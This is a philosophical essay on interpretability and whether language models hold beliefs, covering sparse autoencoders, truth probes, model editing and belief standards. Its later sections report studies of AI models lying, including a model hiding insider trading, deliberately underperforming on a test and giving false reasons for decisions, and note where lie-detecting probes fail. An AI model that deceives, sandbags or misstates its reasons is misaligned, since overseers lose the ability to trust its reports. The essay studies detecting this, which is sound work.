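Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. The true features of real models' activations are unknown, so there the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some components at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easily people could interpret their features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72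 for changing a model's behaviour by editing features.

The last comparison is the hardest to reconcile with the third premise. A successful edit shows that the network uses some information in its activations, but if edits with random features work just as well, success doesn't show that the network divides that information the way the autoencoder does. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, a 2025 paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues cited in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), states a similar conclusion in its title. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) adds that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features.

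Having a choice of descriptions doesn't mean the analyst invented the content. One can cut a map of Toronto into squares of any size, and each square still shows part of the city. The choice of description matters more to someone who claims to have found *the* state that represents a certain thing. The best guide to that state is what the rest of the network responds to. Suppose that only two later units receive the activations 3 and 1, and that one responds to their sum and the other to their difference. The network then uses the quantities 4 and 2. The first autoencoder's description contains neither, and the second's contains 2 but not 4.

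Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. Their word directions line up with the weights of earlier and later parts of the model more broadly than other directions do, so they probably aren't just a convenience for the researchers. But the vocabulary sets the boundaries between these directions. "Prompt injection", a trick for slipping hidden instructions to a model, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". And a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has combined them into anything like the thought that spiders have eight legs.

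## Whether internal states have propositional content

States for "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active in a language model whether it represents that spiders have eight legs, that they don't, or only that somebody has asked if they do. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in an AI system, it matters a great deal whether they combine to mean "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

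The fourth premise is that anything that represents has propositional content, meaning content that a whole sentence could state and that can be true or false. The active words don't have such content individually, and even if they combine into a command, a command can't be true or false.

### Truth conditions, reusable parts and inference

On one standard view, propositions are built from concepts, as sentences are built from words. On another, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. If a maze has food in either its left or its right arm, and a lamp that is either on or off, there are four possible situations. "The food is in the left arm" is true in two of them, and a diagram of the maze that shows food on the left and the lamp lit is accurate in only one.

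On the second view, any state that is correct in some situations and incorrect in the rest has propositional content, because it picks out the set of situations in which it is correct. A mouse's map of its arena therefore has propositional content even if nothing in the mouse resembles a sentence. But this view gives "2 + 2 = 4" and "17 is a prime number" the same content, since both are true in every possible situation, even though a child can believe the first without ever having thought about the second.

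People who ask whether an animal or a machine *believes* something usually want the content of the belief to be more than a set of situations. They want it to have parts that can recur in other thoughts. Somebody who can think that Greg lives in Italy and that Maria lives in Spain should also be able to think that Greg lives in Spain, a requirement the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. People also want the content to play a role in inference, combining with another thought to yield a conclusion that neither supports alone.

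In 2016 Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a test of inference in small children. They hid one sticker in one pair of cups and another in a second pair, then showed the child that one of the four cups was empty. A child who thinks "it's in this cup or that one, and it isn't in this one" will choose the empty cup's partner, which must hold a sticker. If the child has only marked every cup as a possible hiding place and now rules one out, they have no reason to prefer the partner to the other two. Children aged three and over favoured the partner, but those aged two and a half didn't. When Xu and colleagues' mice found nothing at site B and went on to A, they may likewise have been working through a list of places without reasoning by elimination.

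Maps meet some of these requirements. The mark for food can go anywhere on a map, so it is a reusable part. But an ordinary map cannot show that the food is in one of two places, or that there will be food on the left if the lamp is on. If the mapmaker leaves out the food, the map may mean that there isn't any or may leave open whether there is any. A mouse can use a map to follow a route it has never taken, but the map doesn't give the mouse any of the logical connections that the children had to use.

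### Commands and other directive states

Motor commands are a more direct problem for the fourth premise. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that to be a representation and not just a cause, a state that shapes what a system does must make a specific contribution to some outcome and be able to bring that outcome about through different behaviours.

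One of Ward's examples is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. If the same state leads the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, or from a different starting position, it helps explain how the monkey keeps succeeding as conditions change. By contrast, a neuron that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle has only one way to make the muscle contract. Ward calls a state that works this way a trigger, and treats the heart's effect on the blood similarly. The premotor state doesn't have to produce a variety of movements, as long as it would if, say, the monkey lost a finger.

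It is difficult to decide which behaviours count as different. A heart can beat 80 times a minute or 90, and a motor neuron can release its transmitter at different points on a muscle. If these count as different behaviours, hearts and motor neurons represent after all. Ward suggests counting only the differences that matter to the explanation, or only those that the mechanism responding to the state distinguishes. She admits that the first option makes representation depend partly on what somebody wants to explain, and that the second may only move the problem elsewhere. This is a real weakness, but theories of perception have much the same trouble deciding when two views of an object count as different.

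If the premotor state represents something, its content is roughly "grasp that". The monkey may fail to do this, but its failure wouldn't make the content false. A defender of the fourth premise might reply that the content is the proposition that the monkey grasps the object, and that the state is an attitude other than belief toward that proposition. Philosophers commonly treat desires this way. On their view, wanting it to rain and believing it will rain are different attitudes to the same proposition.

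This reply preserves the wording of the premise but does not support the intended conclusion, that every learned system contains states that are true or false in the way sentences are. On a dry day, a wish for rain is unfulfilled rather than false, unlike a belief that it is raining. The reply also has to attribute a proposition about a monkey to a state that may have no way to represent monkeys, when the content "grasp" may be enough for the explanation.

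### Rules that nothing inside has to state

A descriptive sentence can be true of everything a system does without being the content of any state inside it. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise helps to show why, though the example here is simpler than Carroll's, which came from geometry. The tortoise accepts that all dogs have fur and that Rex is a dog, but does not yet accept that Rex has fur. Achilles asks him to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true then Rex has fur. The tortoise agrees, writes it down, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. He now needs a fourth statement, that if the first three are true then Rex has fur, and then a fifth, and so on without end.

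The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is something a thinker does, and not one more thing the thinker believes. A computer that stores "all dogs have fur" as a line of text must also have circuits that act on such lines, and if those circuits worked only by reading another line, something would have to act on that one too. So not everything that guides reasoning can do so by serving as a premise. (The circuits might still have content of some kind. The regress shows only that they don't need to consult it.)

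Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in 1949 against the idea that people act intelligently because they first consider propositions about what to do. People can also consider propositions well or badly, and if doing it well required considering another proposition first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. For example, someone may play chess well without being able to state its principles, or recite them and still play terribly.

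Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of a certain way of moving, that it is a way to ride one. They deny that anyone has to consider this knowledge before using it. People turn doorknobs because they know that this opens doors, without stopping to think about it. This is a good answer to the regress, but it makes it harder to find out whether a skill contains a proposition, because observers can no longer expect to find a moment when the person considers one. If a fielder catches a ball by running so that it seems to move at a constant speed, his success doesn't show whether he knows that this is a way to catch balls or only has the habit.

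Daniel Dennett recounts a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen around the board. Yet no part of the program represented anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from how its parts worked together.

Suppose a chess program scores a position by counting one point for every square its pieces can move to. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. If it moves to the right-hand edge of the board, it can reach 13. The program will therefore tend to bring the queen out, although its only rule is to count squares, and that rule applies equally to bishops and rooks.

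Dennett thinks that attributing a belief to the program is justified if it picks out a real and useful pattern in what the program does. That is a reasonable use of the word "belief", but it doesn't support the fourth premise, which is about the content of an inner state. The state that produces this behavior stands for a number of squares. An engineer who wanted to remove the "belief" about the queen would find no state with that content to delete, and if she changed the points for squares, the program would play its bishops differently too. Chalmers makes a related observation about language models. Researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's models that was active when the model was being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so the feature needn't contain the thought "I will be sycophantic", or any thought about sycophancy.

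### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Neural networks might turn out to have no separate states for propositions at all. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them. (Ramsey is the philosopher who later posed the job description challenge.)

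Ramsey, Stich and Garon start from the common-sense view of beliefs, which they call *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs have content, they cause behaviour and other beliefs, and they are functionally discrete, so one can have an effect while another has none. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says that he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train, Clouseau infers that he is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

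Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A classifies sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Eight digits stand for the subject of a sentence and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 followed by 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two sentences it hadn't been trained on, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

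If every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, the network has 64 weights leading to the hidden units, 4 leading to the output, and 5 fixed numbers added to the units' totals. The same 73 numbers produce all sixteen answers. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with a 1, so the first input unit is on for every sentence, and changing any of its four weights can shift all sixteen outputs. The network has no separate group of weights for dogs' fur that an engineer could remove without affecting the other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one sentence played a part in its answer to another.

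They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the added sentence. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks usually start training from random values, and two of them can end up with quite different weights even if they learn exactly the same sentences. But this variation gives them another argument. People ordinarily assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur has something psychological in common, whereas the many networks that could store this fact might have nothing in common that could be described in terms of their weights.

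They conclude that if networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, beliefs will turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. They offer no argument that human memory does work this way. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that it doesn't.

### Activations, dispositions and distributed causes

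One reply is that the belief lies in the activations. Each sentence given to Network A, such as "Dogs have fur", produces its own set of values in the four hidden units, and that set could be the network's representation of the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. A network also has only one overall pattern at a time, but people have many beliefs at once.

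A lasting belief could be the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when queried, since that disposition does last, but this brings back the problem of Clouseau. The same weights dispose the network to react in one way to the hotel and in another to the train, so nobody can say which disposition contributed to his conclusion about the butler.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks the argument goes wrong earlier. Even if no separate part of the network represents a sentence, the representation can still have effects, because a state spread over many weights can be a cause. Nor does a thing have to be discrete at every level of description. She gives the example of the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a definite effect on the body even if its chemical parts have no definite role. The example is unfortunate, since biologists can trace the disease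 to one changed letter of DNA. A better example is a traffic jam, which can make somebody late for work even though an engineer would describe each car without mentioning jams.

Egan adds that common sense has no theory of how the brain holds beliefs. People explained one another's actions by their beliefs long before anyone had heard of neurons, and she thinks they would be entitled to continue even if brains turned out to resemble Network A. She also doubts that beliefs come and go strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

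She is right that a cause can be spread out, but the question about Clouseau remains. We can say that he relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train only if someone could, at least in principle, alter one belief and leave the other alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if researchers found a hidden way in which networks like theirs store propositions separately. The network with two weights shows on a small scale how that could happen, because an engineer could change one of its answers without changing the other, even though both answers used both weights.

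Some experiments on language models have since found something similar on a larger scale. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues located the layers of one model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then changed the model so that it completed the sentence with "Rome". A prompt asking how to visit the tower now produced advice to travel to Rome. This looks as if the edit replaced a single belief, with some of the consequences that a new belief should have. But when the prompt began with Rome and asked about its tower, the Eiffel Tower didn't appear in the answer. Someone who believed that the tower had moved to Rome would probably mention it, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower, perhaps the text the model produces after the words "Eiffel Tower".

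### Keeping a log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to look for whole propositions inside AI systems, together with the system's attitude to each one. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. The attitude matters because a system that represents that lenders often refuse loans to some group may be describing an injustice, or it may have that outcome as its goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log". For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also record which earlier thoughts were the reasons for later ones, and which mechanisms produced them. The log couldn't list everything, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is also committed to "Paris is in France or the moon is made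 of cheese", and to endlessly many statements like it. He therefore suggests recording only active thoughts, or only the most important ones.

No existing method comes close, for reasons that differ from one method to another:

| Method | What it finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and editing, as with the Eiffel Tower | One fact at a time, chosen beforehand | Anything the researcher didn't think to look for, and goals |
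| Probes | Facts for which the researcher already knows the right answers | Goals and other attitudes |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of features, many of them concepts | How the concepts combine |
| The model's written reasoning | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals | Any guarantee that they match what happens inside |

Combining concepts is the hardest part of propositional content to do without, because "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Spain" uses the same concepts as "Greg lives in Spain and Maria lives in Italy". In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to pick out names from a model's activations, another to pick out countries, and a third to match each name to its country. The third probe relies on their finding that the activations for a matching name and country share values in a certain part. Together, the probes can recover the fact that Greg lives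 in Italy without training on that pair. This is good evidence of reusable parts, though in a small domain with a fixed list of relations.

Written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it may not solve the problem. Experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 suggested that models often misstate the reasons for their answers. A log made from these accounts could therefore contain propositions that had no effect on the answer.

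### Four standards for belief

A probe that correctly labels sentences as true or false may still not have found a belief of the model's. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should be *accurate* about matters on which the model ought to be right, and *coherent*, so that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. It should also be *uniform*, so that the model represents truth in much the same way across subjects such as cities and arithmetic. Finally, the model should *use* the state to produce its output. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model meets all four.

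Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on it. An economist can find out what someone believes by offering bets, but this works poorly on a language model because it can't spend its winnings. They also say that models make no long-term plans and can do little except produce text. That was a fair description of most models in 2024, but it is less true of systems that now use other software to carry out long tasks. The actions of these systems give an observer more evidence.

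A probe's accuracy alone proved a poor guide to whether it was detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they tested the probes on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give.

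A small example shows how a probe could fail this way. Suppose that the first of two activations is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the same for ordinary statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe that adds them together works perfectly on ordinary statements:

| | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 2 |
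| False, ordinary | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On negated statements the sum is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance, even though the first activation still gives the right answer. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models have one direction for truth in general and another that reverses when a statement is negated. Such a model could meet the uniformity requirement even if a badly chosen probe suggests that it doesn't. But this can't fully explain the earlier failure, because the probes still did badly after some training on other negated statements.

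Coherence has the advantage that a researcher can test it without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer gives "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. If p is the probability it gives to a statement and q the probability it gives to the negation, training makes this quantity small:

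(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that satisfies the first by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 get a penalty of 0.25.

But a probe for what most people in the West believe could also output 0.9 and 0.1, and so could a probe for what is true in some novel. Both would be coherent, but neither would measure what the model itself takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want researchers to apply the standards together. What most Westerners believe is false on some subjects, so checking accuracy across many subjects might expose the first probe. It wouldn't always, because researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the common view is usually right.

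The remaining question is whether a model uses such a state as a person uses a belief. Imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher alters its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this suggests that it was relying on the state as one relies on a belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried a simpler test of this sort in 2023, by altering the supposed state for truth while a model judged whether a statement was true. Such tests are harder to run across many tasks, because nobody knows in general what a model is trying to do with its beliefs. For example, accurate beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, even though they say different things.

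### Later results on lies

Results from 2025 were better but showed a similar problem with generalisation. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained simple probes to tell honest answers from deceptive ones in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on situations that included a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. Even so, the researchers did not think they were good enough for a robust defence.

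Later in 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested three ways of detecting lies on over 70,000 honest and dishonest answers from four models. The methods regularly missed certain kinds of lie, especially lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. Examining internal states would be most useful in those cases. A probe that works mainly on lies already visible in the text may be responding to signs of a deceptive situation, such as an instruction to mislead, rather than to a difference between what the model says and what it believes.

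Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude give better evidence that the model uses its internal states, since swapping "France" for "China" inside the model changed several of its answers at once. But their word directions represent concepts, so the swaps don't show that the model holds a proposition to be true. The swap could change what the model is thinking about without changing anything it believes about France.

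### Deception and moral status

A model that says something false may be mistaken. To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, it must represent the statement as false and say it to make the other person believe it. If a model tells an inspector that a trade was legal, a probe might show that its activations carry the information that the trade was illegal. This wouldn't establish deception, because the information might have no effect on the answer, just as the "Spanish" direction had no effect on Claude's ability to continue a passage in Spanish. The model might also be continuing a story in which a trader lies, without trying to make the inspector believe anything.

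These possibilities call for different remedies. If the information isn't reaching the answer, engineers could train the model to use what it already has. If the model is using the information to choose a convincing falsehood, giving it better information could help it lie more effectively. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar worry about a model that interviews job applicants. It might reject an applicant because of her race and give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision. She loses the job either way, but whether the model lied depends on what it represents about its own reasons.

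The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 against saying that language models know or believe things, because all a basic language model fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people came to keep track of many truths as a result. A model might also keep track of truth because that helps it to predict text. This seems right, but it shows only that the model could have beliefs. A network that predicted well by other means could still fail all four standards.

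Chalmers defends these attributions. He thinks that goals and models of the world are too useful in explaining AI systems to give up, and that a complete description of a network's calculations could predict what it does without explaining why. He doesn't see models' unreliability as a serious objection, since people are often wrong too, and a model that gives a different answer each time may have no settled belief on that question. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and aims for a target temperature.

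The proposal makes his position easy to accept but also reduces what follows from it. Nobody thinks that a thermostat with a match under its strip is lying about the temperature, or that it suffers when the room stays cold. To call a model deceptive, someone needs to show that it can represent a statement as false, represent what the listener will conclude, and use both in choosing its words. This requires reusable parts and a role in inference, which a thermostat lacks, but it may not require consciousness.

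Moral status may have different requirements. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some AI agents built on language models may already have wellbeing, partly because they have beliefs and desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings matter for their own sake will reject this regardless of the probe results. Chalmers reports that few people believe current systems have moral status, but he allows that a future system might be both conscious and able to reflect on its reasons. Recording such a system's thoughts without permission could violate its privacy, much as recording a person's would, and he thinks people would have to weigh that wrong against the harm the log might prevent.
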